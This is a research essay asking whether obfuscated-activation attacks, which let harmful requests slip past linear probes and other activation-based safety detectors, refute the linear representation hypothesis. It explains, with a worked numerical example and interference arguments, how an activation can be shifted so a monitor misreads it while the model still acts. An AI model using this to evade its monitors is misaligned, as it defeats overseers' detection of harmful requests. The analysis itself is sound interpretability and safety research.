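# What obfuscated-activation attacks do and do not show about the linear representation hypothesis

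## The linear representation hypothesis and the argument from fooled probes

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that neural networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, the space of vectors (lists of numbers) that a network computes between input and output. A concept can be almost any property of a text, such as being in French, being about a man, or asking for something harmful. The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found regularities in these vectors. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The present wording of the hypothesis comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. *A Survey on the Linear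 Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

The claim matters to people who run language models because, if harmfulness is a direction, a detector that needs very little computation can monitor a model's activations for harmful requests. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that on optimised inputs a model can carry out harmful requests while linear probes, non-linear probes and detectors of unusual activations miss them, with some loss of performance on a complex task.

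Whether fooled probes refute the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) depends on what the hypothesis implies, and the name covers at least half a dozen different claims. The argument against it is that if harmfulness were a direction inside the model, a detector that measures activations along that direction should not miss it, and since attacks make detectors miss it, harmfulness must not be a direction.

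### Activations, directions and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of d numbers called the activation, written h, where d is usually in the thousands. A direction is a vector of length one in the same space. To a first approximation, a model encodes French as a direction if French text shifts activations one way along that direction and English text shifts them the other way.

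A linear probe is a classifier that gives an activation h the score w·h + b. The term w is a list of d weights, w·h multiplies each weight by the matching entry of h and adds the results, and b is a single number that sets the threshold. The probe classifies the concept as present if the score is above zero and absent otherwise. To build a probe for harmfulness, a researcher collects requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, runs the model on them, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then adjusts w and b, but not the model, so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

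Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to measure how well a simple classifier can read task-relevant information at different depths of a network. The classifier is deliberately simple because a more powerful one might learn the task from scratch, and its success would then be evidence about the classifier rather than the model. Lee and colleagues trace this worry to work by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019. Linear probes work surprisingly often, and there is no settled explanation of why they should in a network with many non-linear steps. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) looks for an explanation in the network's architecture.

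A probe's score, w·h + b, depends only on how far the activation h lies along w. Adding any vector u perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged, because w·u = 0 and so w·(h + u) + b = w·h + b. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, for example, the activations (3, 1) and (3, −50) both score 1. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, there are 3,999 independent directions in which an activation can move without changing its score. A detector for one concept should ignore the others, so this is not in itself a defect, but it means that two activations with the same score may have nothing else in common.

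The probe direction w need not be the direction along which the model encodes the concept. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a probe and a shift in activations are different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as d numbers. For example, if making a text French moves its activation by v = (1, 1), the probe w = (1, 1) detects the move. We can stretch the second coordinate by a factor of ten and have the next layer's weights undo the stretch, so that the network computes exactly what it did before. The shift becomes (1, 10), and the probe that gives the same scores as before becomes (1, 0.1). The product w·v is still 2, but the two vectors are now almost at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them has dropped from 1 to about 0.2). So "the harmfulness direction" can mean either the way activations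 move when a request turns harmful or the weights that detect the movement.

### What people have meant by "linear"

The linear representation hypothesis, as worded in 2022, is that neural networks represent input features, which are roughly concepts, as directions in activation space. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak reading, on which networks represent some or many of their features this way, from a strong reading, on which they represent all or the vast majority this way.

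Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form probably false. One of his reasons comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player can move knights correctly by relying on habits and heuristics, without storing the rule for knights explicitly. A network might likewise have a capacity without having a direction, or any other explicit item, that represents it. Models also represent some features in other shapes, such as the days of the week on a circle.

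A single counterexample would refute the strong form but not the weak one. If someone proved that a model does not encode harmfulness as a direction, the claim about "all" would be false, but a defender of the weak form could still reply that harmfulness was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues complain about this kind of reply. They find that most papers that mention the LRH rely on something like the weak form, which is harder to test than the strong form despite its name.

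The word "linear" is also ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, conceded that the original definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He now means only the mathematical behaviour, which has two parts. The first is that features combine by addition, so if features with vectors W₁ and W₂ are present at strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation contains x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The second is that a feature grows stronger by scaling, so doubling its intensity doubles the length of its vector and leaves the direction unchanged. A feature that needs a plane or a curved surface can still satisfy both conditions. Olah regards this as the claim worth defending. He thinks most interpretability methods would need little change if many-dimensional features were discovered, but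 that the field would have to start over if features did not add and scale.

Addition and scaling describe how a model writes features into an activation, but not how well those features can be read out. Olah considered also requiring that a linear function recover a feature's intensity up to some amount of noise. He left this condition out of his definition, and was not confident how to formalise it or whether it belonged there. The condition follows from the others for well-separated one-dimensional features, but might not for more crowded ones. The most influential recent statement of what "linear" means therefore does not require features to be readable.

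### Subspace, measurement and intervention

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three ideas that people had been using under the one name:

- **Subspace:** pairs of words that differ only in one concept differ by vectors that point the same way. "Queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the probability that the concept takes a given value.
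- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They then proved that the three hang together, and the core of the proof is short. At its last layer a language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). Each word y in the vocabulary has a vector γ(y) of its own, and the model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Ask how much likelier "queen" is than "king", and everything to do with other words cancels:

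log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the subspace form holds, the difference in brackets is a positive multiple of a fixed vector g, which is the same for "woman" and "man" and every other such pair. The log-odds are then a positive number times λ(x)·g. So g works as a linear probe, and the sign of λ(x)·g determines which of the two words the model gives the higher probability. The derivation holds for any vector λ(x), including one that no ordinary text would produce.

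Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, including verb forms, country and capital, male and female, and several pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. A French–Spanish direction computed from word pairs alone also separated random passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male–female direction did not. When they added a male-to-female vector to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" became the most probable next word, and a large enough addition pushed "king" out of the top five.

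Two limits on this result matter for harmfulness. First, the theorem covers only the last layer, and Park and colleagues say explicitly that they do not address the intermediate layers, where researchers usually find that probes work best. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, which covered refusal, truthfulness and four other traits in a 28-layer model, probing and steering both peaked at layer 15. Second, the concept in the theorem is a property of the model's next word, but whether a request is harmful is a property of the input. No pair of next words captures the difference between harmful and harmless requests the way "king" and "queen" capture a difference in gender.

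A fitted probe also picks up correlations in its training data that g does not. If the French text in the training set happened to be mostly about men, a probe for French would learn to treat maleness as a sign of French, because that would improve its accuracy on that data. This correlation doesn't affect g, which comes from word pairs that differ only in language. A probe for harmfulness is fitted to whatever harmful and harmless requests a researcher could collect, and those may differ in other ways too, so its w is a mixture of whatever features distinguish the two sets.

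### Storing a feature and reading it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, February 2026) gives the clearest demonstration, a mathematical one, that writing features linearly into an activation is different from being able to read them out linearly. It splits the LRH into linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is a fixed vector for it. Linear accessibility means that every feature i also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation is within a small error ε of zᵢ for every input in a stated set S.

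When a layer encodes a few features linearly, linear probes can also read them. Suppose a two-dimensional layer encodes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). These vectors are not perpendicular, but the probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" still read both features perfectly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's vector. A text with 0.7 of "cat" and 0.2 of "happy" gives the activation (0.9, 0.2), and the probes return 0.7 and 0.2. Such probes exist for any number of features whose vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as features.

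Language models presumably need far more features than they have dimensions, so the feature vectors must overlap, which is called superposition. The features can still be recovered because few are active at a time. Let m be the number of features and k the most that any one input activates. If the decoder can be non-linear, classical results on compressed sensing show that on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every feature exactly. Such a decoder looks for the smallest combination of features that adds up to the activation. If the decoder must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and that on the order of k²·log m are enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for a non-linear decoder and roughly quadruples it for a linear one.

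The k² arises because, when k features are active, the score for each one picks up a small error from each of the others, and in the worst case these errors all have the same sign. To keep their total under ε, each overlap must stay below about ε/k. Packing m vectors with overlaps that small takes a number of dimensions proportional to 1/overlap², and so to k². The harder half of the proof shows that no other arrangement does much better, even if the probe vectors can differ from the vectors that store the features. Garg and colleagues build an example in which each feature's probe vector is almost perpendicular to its storage vector, yet the probes still read the features accurately. The two vectors must coincide only if their lengths are limited.

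Deciding whether a feature is on or off is at most slightly easier than recovering its value. Nearly the same lower bound holds for binary features when the probe's score only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, which is exactly the case of w·h + b > 0. Passing the score through an increasing function such as a sigmoid does not help either.

Suppose a layer's size falls between the two requirements. It stores all its features linearly, and a non-linear decoder can recover them exactly. But for any choice of probe vectors and thresholds, some feature will be misread on some input with only a few active features. This proves that linear storage does not guarantee reliable linear reading. Garg and colleagues prove bounds and do not measure where any real model falls relative to them, so the result is not evidence that harmfulness in particular is one of the misread features.

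### Claims that can be false

Lee and colleagues argue that nobody should ask simply whether the LRH is true. The answer changes with the model, the layer, the concept and the data. GloVe word embeddings, for instance, scored 75% on one set of "king is to queen" analogies and under 30% on a larger one. In a small model trained on records of Othello games, probes predicted whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested that the model did not encode the board linearly. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, so the model did encode the board linearly, but relative to the player to move.

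Their proposed definition therefore fixes everything before it claims anything. It requires:

- a model M;
- a location l inside it, meaning a layer together with the token position or positions;
- a distribution D of inputs on which to evaluate the claim;
- a feature, specified by a rule y(x) that gives the correct label for each input x, a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a given answer is, and a tolerance ε of zero or more.

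Write h(x) for the activation that M computes at l on input x. The definition then has two parts.

Model M linearly represents the feature at layer l over distribution D if and only if there are weights W and a bias b for which the average loss ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x)), over inputs x drawn from D, is at most ε.

**Representation use.** To test whether M uses a representation that passes this test, we choose an intervention that edits h(x) to change the feature. M causally uses the representation over D if replacing the original activation with the edited one produces the corresponding change in M's output.

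For a yes-or-no concept, W is the w of an ordinary probe. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. So "this model linearly represents harmfulness at layer 15, over ordinary user requests, with tolerance 0.01" is the testable claim that some linear probe at layer 15 gets at least 99% of ordinary requests right.

A model can form a representation without using it. For example, a probe might detect the language of a request from a layer's activations even if no later computation uses that information. Probing alone cannot show whether the information is used, which requires intervening on the activations and observing the output. Much confusion comes from people who use a probe to show that a representation exists and then write as though they had shown that the model uses it.

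*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) observes that even a very successful probe cannot establish the stronger claim that a concept spans the dominant directions in which activations vary. The probe would do just as well if the concept were present linearly but accounted for only a small part of the variation. An argument from a probe's success to how the model organises its activations therefore relies on an unstated premise, as does the argument from a probe's failure.

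### The argument, written out

Put as a chain of premises, the inference from fooled probes to a false hypothesis looks like this:

1. If the LRH is true, the model encodes the harmfulness of requests linearly at the layer in question.
2. If a model encodes a concept linearly at a layer, then one fixed linear probe reads that concept correctly there on every input.
3. For any linear probe for harmfulness, there is some optimised input that contains a harmful request and that the probe scores as harmless.
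4. So no fixed linear probe reads harmfulness correctly on every input. (From 3.)
5. So the model does not encode harmfulness linearly. (From 2 and 4.)
6. So the LRH is false. (From 1 and 5.)

The argument is valid. Premise 3 goes beyond the evidence, since researchers have fooled only the probes they tried, but it is a reasonable extrapolation, and the discussion below does not require it to be false. Premise 1 requires the strong form of the LRH, with "all" in it, and fails on the weak form.

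People leave out premise 2 when they state the argument informally, but the argument depends almost entirely on it. The premise turns a claim about how a model encodes a concept into a guarantee about how a detector performs in the worst case.

There is still a decent case that a fixed linear probe could read any concept the network uses. Elhage and colleagues found linear encoding attractive partly because it makes features easy for the network itself to pick up. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activation and applies a simple non-linearity, so it can select a linearly encoded feature in one step. Garg and colleagues cite that passage as an example of treating representation and accessibility as the same thing. On this view, the network already contains a linear probe for every concept it uses, with weights that training fixed for all inputs.

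A network can perform very well with a readout that sometimes errs, as long as errors are rare on the sort of text it meets, and many other neurons and later layers can correct them. Suppose that some neuron does read harmfulness with its own weighted sum, and consider an evading activation, meaning one on which the fitted probe misses a harmful request. If the neuron reads that activation correctly, a linear readout exists that works where the probe failed, so the fault lies in how the probe was fitted. If the neuron reads it incorrectly, the model's own readout of a linear encoding has failed in the same way as the probe. A non-linear encoding would also explain the miss, but the miss alone gives no reason to prefer that explanation.

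So the question is which versions of the LRH actually contain premise 2.

| Version | What it requires | Does it imply one probe that is right on every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form (Smith) | Some or many features are directions | No |
| Strong form (Smith) | All features, or nearly all, are directions | No, unless the activation is exactly a sum of linearly independent feature vectors |
| Addition and scaling (Anthropic) | Features add up, and grow by lengthening | No, with the same exception |
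| Subspace (Park and colleagues) | Paired words differ along a common direction | Only by way of the measurement theorem |
| Measurement (Park and colleagues) | A fixed vector gives the log-odds of paired next words | Yes, at the last layer, for the model's own choice of word |
| Intervention (Park and colleagues) | Adding a vector changes one concept alone | No |
| Linear accessibility (Garg and colleagues) | Probes recover every feature within ε on a set S | Yes, for inputs in S, if ε is small enough |
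| Formation (Lee and colleagues) | Some probe's average loss over D is at most ε | Only if ε is zero and D covers every input |
| Use (Lee and colleagues) | Editing the encoding changes the output to match | No, beyond what formation implies |

The measurement theorem is the only entry that guarantees outright that something holds for every input, but the guarantee concerns the model's reply rather than the harmfulness of the request. The last layer may well contain a vector that shows, for any input, whether the model is about to begin its reply with a word of refusal or a word of agreement. If the model has misjudged a harmful request and is about to comply, that vector will accurately indicate that it is about to comply.

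Formation is closer to the case at hand, and it shows how far ordinary LRH claims are from premise 2. Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.01 and one request in a million in D is optimised. If the probe misses all of the optimised requests, the average loss rises by 0.000001, so a claim that was true before almost certainly remains true. Premise 2 follows from the definition only if ε is zero and D gives some weight to every possible input, so that a single error anywhere would refute the claim. A probe with 99% accuracy on ordinary text is not evidence for that stricter hypothesis, but it is the kind of probe people have in mind when they call a concept linearly encoded.

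D could also consist entirely of optimised inputs. The claim about that distribution is legitimate, and it might be false even if the claim about ordinary requests is true. But formation requires only that some W and b work over D, and the failure of a probe fitted to ordinary requests does not show that none exist. To test this, one would have to collect the optimised inputs, label them, and try to fit a new probe to their activations.

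Linear accessibility is the version of the hypothesis most vulnerable to fooled probes, because it makes a claim about every input in S rather than the average one. A single input in S on which the probe for harmfulness must fail would refute it. In the theorems, however, S is the set of inputs that activate at most k features, and an optimised input may fall outside it. If the input's activation is a sum of a few familiar features, the probe's failure counts against linear accessibility, though not against linear storage. The theorems do not cover an input whose activation mixes hundreds of features that ordinary text never combines.

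## Why a linear encoding can be misread in the worst case

Even if a model encodes a concept along a single direction and relies on nothing else, a linear probe that is right 99.7% of the time can miss the concept on an activation chosen to make it fail. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens.

### A probe that points slightly the wrong way

Take a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a yes-or-no concept c, which equals +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. Suppose that every activation has the form

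h = 3cu + noise

Here u is a direction, and the noise is an independent random number in each dimension, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The rest of the model uses only u·h and treats the concept as present when that number is above zero. So the concept is encoded as a direction by construction, and the model uses that direction. The model classifies 99.87% of activations correctly, and errs only when the noise along u outweighs the signal of 3.

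A researcher who does not know u fits a probe to labelled activations and ends up with

w = 0.9u + 0.436v

where v is a direction perpendicular to u. The threshold term b is zero, and w has length one, because 0.9² + 0.436² = 1. When the concept is present, the probe's score averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 1. The score therefore lands on the correct side of zero about 99.7% of the time. Pointing slightly the wrong way costs the probe about two extra errors per thousand activations, which a test set of a few hundred would not reveal.

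The v in this probe may be just noise. One simple way to fit a probe is to subtract the average negative activation from the average positive one. With about 1,900 labelled examples, this typically gives a probe as close to u as w is, and v is the noise that did not average out across the 4,096 dimensions. With 100,000 examples, the coefficient on v falls from 0.436 to about 0.07. But v may also be a real feature that accompanied the concept in the training data, like the maleness of the French texts in the earlier example, in which case more data of the same kind does not remove it.

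Many shifts to a typical activation with the concept present will reduce the probe's score to zero, but they have very different effects on the model.

| Shift | Probe's score (w·h) | Model's reading (u·h) | How often noise alone goes that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 3 | |
| 6.2 along −v | 0 | 3 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 2.7 along −w | 0 | 0.57 | 3.5 in 1,000 |
| 3 along −u | 0 | 0 | 1.3 in 1,000 |

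The shift along −v brings the activation to the probe's boundary, and any further shift makes the probe wrongly classify the concept as absent. The model's reading stays at exactly 3, because v is perpendicular to u. The encoding is as linear as before, and the model still reads it correctly.

A shift along −u gives the same probe score but removes the concept from the activation, so the model's reading falls along with the probe's. If the shift goes past 3, both the model and the probe treat the concept as absent, and it would be odd to say that the probe has misread the activation. The shortest route to the boundary, along −w, combines both kinds of shift and leaves the model with a weak positive reading of 0.57. All three shifts produce a score of zero, so we cannot tell from the score alone which one occurred.

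Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the shift along −v, even with a test set of a million activations, because noise along v reaches −6.2 only about once in 3.5 billion. Yet the shifted activation has a normal length. A typical activation has a length of about 64.1, nearly all of it noise, and the shift increases this by 0.5%, to about 64.4. That increase is smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary activations' lengths, which is about 0.7.

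The direction of the shift matters much more than its length. A shift of 6.2 in a random direction typically changes the probe's score by only about 0.1, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to w. A probe can therefore be very robust to random disturbances and still fail on one that someone has chosen. Accuracy on a test set measures robustness to random disturbances and gives very little information about robustness to chosen ones.

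A better probe is harder to fool in this way, but only a probe that matches u exactly is immune. If the coefficient on v is 0.07, the shift along −v has to be about 44 instead of 6.2, and it makes the activation 22% longer.

The example ignores the fact that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a shift of 6.2 might be ordinary along one direction and extreme along another. It also assumes that some sequence of tokens produces the shifted activation, which is not guaranteed. The evasion results show that optimised inputs can produce activations that detectors misread, but not that they do so through a sideways shift like this one. The example does show that a probe can be fooled even when the encoding is perfectly linear.

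### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

Researchers found this problem in image classifiers long before anyone used probes to monitor a language model. An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks were vulnerable to such inputs because they were too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

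Many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the classifier gives each pixel a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and we can change each pixel by at most 0.01. If we change every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.1. In general, with n inputs, weights of average magnitude m and changes of size ε, the aligned changes add up to εmn. This total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only ε.

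Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe but takes the image itself as input. They trained it to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images. They then changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss. People can still read the altered digits, but the classifier's error rate rose to 99%.

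This result is close to a real version of the worked example. By the definition of representation formation, the pixels represent "3 or 7" linearly over ordinary images with a tolerance of 0.016, because a linear classifier achieves this. The same classifier gets almost everything wrong on adversarially chosen images. The failure can't be due to a non-linear encoding inside a network, because the classifier works directly on the pixels.

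Goodfellow and colleagues also compared chosen changes with random ones. After ordinary training, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training it on adversarial images as well reduced the rate to 17.9%. In two control runs, they trained on images with random noise of the same size instead, and the network still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial images. They argued that random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so it rarely changes the classifier's output much.

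The same paper contains an early version of the argument from fooled probes. Its review of earlier work suggests that classifiers with adversarial examples are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. That may be true of many image classifiers, but the linear explanation gives a reason not to infer it from the errors alone, because a linear classifier in many dimensions would make such errors anyway.

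The linear explanation assumes that a deep network behaves roughly linearly between an image and its adversarial counterpart. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) raised a serious objection to it. The paper introduced an exact way to check this assumption for networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are linear within each one. The method finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one region to another. If the strict form of the explanation were right, the whole line from an image to its adversarial counterpart would lie in one region.

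Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line crossed many linear pieces, and tended to cross more than a line of the same length in a random direction. For normally trained networks on one of their two image datasets, the median ratio was 1.36, although for a quarter of the images it was 0.99 or less. They recognised that the explanation didn't require strict linearity, since neighbouring pieces might have nearly the same slope. So they also compared the slope at the original image with the slopes along the line, and found an average error above 250%. Networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the input. This counts against the view that too much linearity makes networks vulnerable to attack.

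The objection counts against the linear explanation for deep image classifiers, but much less for a probe, because a probe computes its score from the activation in one linear step and the arithmetic is exact for that step. The non-linearity comes earlier, between the input and the activation, and affects which shifts in the activation an input can produce and how hard they are to find.

### Interference between features

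In the worked example, no attack can fool a probe if w equals u exactly, because anything that changes the probe's reading also changes the model's. Superposition removes that guarantee. When feature directions overlap, even a probe that points exactly along a feature's direction can misread it. We therefore cannot assume from a linear encoding that a correct probe exists and researchers have not found it.

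Suppose an activation is a sum of features, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and fᵢ is its direction. Write ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ for the dot product of two directions, which measures their overlap. Reading feature j along its own direction gives

fⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩

where the sum runs over every feature i other than j. The first term is the strength that the probe should report. The sum is interference from the other features.

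On ordinary inputs the interference is small, because few features are active and their overlaps have mixed signs, so they partly cancel. Suppose 100 features each have an overlap of 0.05 with feature j, and each changes in strength by 0.2. Each change then shifts the reading of feature j by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. With random signs, the total shift is typically about 0.1. If an attacker chooses the signs so that all the shifts add up, the total is 1.0, which is enough to cancel a feature of strength 1. The attacker can do this with small changes to features that are unrelated in meaning to feature j.

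*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains how a neuron can suppress small spurious readings from ordinary interference by learning a negative threshold term, so that a stray 0.1 has no effect. But the term has a fixed size, and coordinated interference can exceed it. The errors can also accumulate, since spurious features at one layer become inputs to the next.

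A probe perpendicular to every other feature, like the probes for "cat" and "happy" in the earlier example, would avoid the interference. But when there are many more features than dimensions, such a probe usually does not exist.

Interference can make a probe fail while the model still acts on the concept only if the two read feature j along different vectors. If they used the same vector, the same interference would distort both readings. Suppose the probe uses w and the model uses r. The interference is then a sum of overlaps with w in the probe's score and a sum of overlaps with r in the model's reading. Terms that all have the same sign in the first sum may have nearly random signs in the second, so the probe might be off by 1.0 and the model by 0.1. In practice, w and r detect the same feature and will share some overlaps, so the model's reading should also be distorted, but less. This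 may partly explain why evasion somewhat reduces the model's performance on complex tasks, though interference is only one candidate explanation.

### Experiments on superposition and vulnerability

Elhage and colleagues ran the first experiments on this link in the 2022 paper that gave the LRH its present wording. They used toy models, networks so small that the researcher knows every feature in advance. Each model compresses a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct the list. How much superposition it learns depends on sparsity, which is how often each feature is zero. If every feature is always present, the model stores only as many as it has dimensions. As features become rarer, it stores more, because overlapping features interfere with each other less often.

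Elhage and colleagues calculated the most damaging small change to the input for each feature and used the worst of these to measure a model's vulnerability. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

They then used a stronger attack, with changes up to 10% of the average length of the input, on 30 models of varying sparsity. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the models stored features in pairs, with the two features sharing one dimension and pointing in opposite directions. So vulnerability depends on how the features overlap as well as on the number of features per dimension. The dip is what one would expect from the interference sum, since a feature that overlaps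 with only one other can receive interference from only one source.

Gorton and Lewis also ran the experiment in reverse. They trained new toy models on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, which made the models more robust. The robust models stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, features in the ordinary model overlapped about twice as much on average as those in the robust one.

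Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network is weaker. They used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they trained separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, to rebuild each activation from a few learned features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They could not think of any other change that would have this effect, but robust training might concentrate activations in fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlapped less.

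They also counted the active autoencoder features. In the last stage of the ordinary network, a clean image activated about 126 features on average, and an image from a strong, many-step attack activated about 351. This fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. Images from a simpler one-step attack activated only about 128, although in the earliest layers that attack raised the count by more than a quarter.

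Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted what successful attacks should look like. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network had to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Because the task has an exact rule, the researchers could check whether a changed input still belonged to its original class, which usually requires judgement with images.

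For this network, one can calculate the most damaging change directly. If wⱼ and wₖ are the vectors the network uses to read the correct class and the target class, the best attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to how closely its direction aligns with wₖ − wⱼ. An ordinary search procedure found attacks very close to this prediction. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random changes.

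The most informative result comes from the case without superposition, where the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. The network learned to store the classes at right angles, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. In the worked example, this corresponds to allowing only shifts along −u.

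They also found an explanation for why the same attack often works on different networks. When the training data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks on one also succeeded on another, compared with 5% when the data didn't determine the arrangement.

The researchers then tested vision transformers, which are image classifiers with an architecture similar to a language model's. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final classification to see whether the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car also raises its score for "ship" and lowers its score for "horse". With ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Networks without a narrow layer showed a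 similar pattern when training pushed their activations into fewer effective dimensions.

Two features of the vision experiments limit what they show. First, the narrowest layer reduced the network's ordinary accuracy on the ten-class task from 89% to 59%, so these were not very good classifiers. The researchers report, however, that the overlaps followed the same trend in another architecture that lost less accuracy. Second, attacks still succeeded when the layer had ten dimensions for the ten classes, and the overlaps predicted little about those attacks. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, which seems right.

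All of this evidence comes from toy models and image classifiers. The attacks in these experiments made the network itself give wrong outputs, whereas an obfuscated-activation attack fools a separate detector while the model still carries out the request. So the experiments support the claim that overlapping linear features can make a linear readout fail on chosen inputs, but they do not measure how much this interference contributes to the failure of any harmfulness probe in a language model.

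### If neurons are clean, is there still interference?

In late 2026 several researchers challenged superposition, the idea that language models pack unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early evidence from image models. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many people, including Cammarata, had interpreted such cases as arbitrary packing. Cammarata now attributes most of them to problems with the architecture, weak tools, and neurons that grow from one concept into related ones. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, if one counts positive and negative activations separately.

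In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's activation. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Even if the findings are right, they would not undermine most of the interference account, because they are about neurons, and probes usually read something else.

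A neuron is a unit inside one layer, but probes for harmfulness typically read the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in which Shone and Dunlap traced neurons, each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, so about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Even if each neuron had exactly one meaning, and only one in fifty wrote something that no other neuron writes, about 9,000 different vectors would have to share 4,096 dimensions, so they could not all be perpendicular. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that neurons in different layers write into one shared space.

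Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs much more compression and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. She also doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice. Still, she expects the crowding to be in the residual stream, where probes take their readings.

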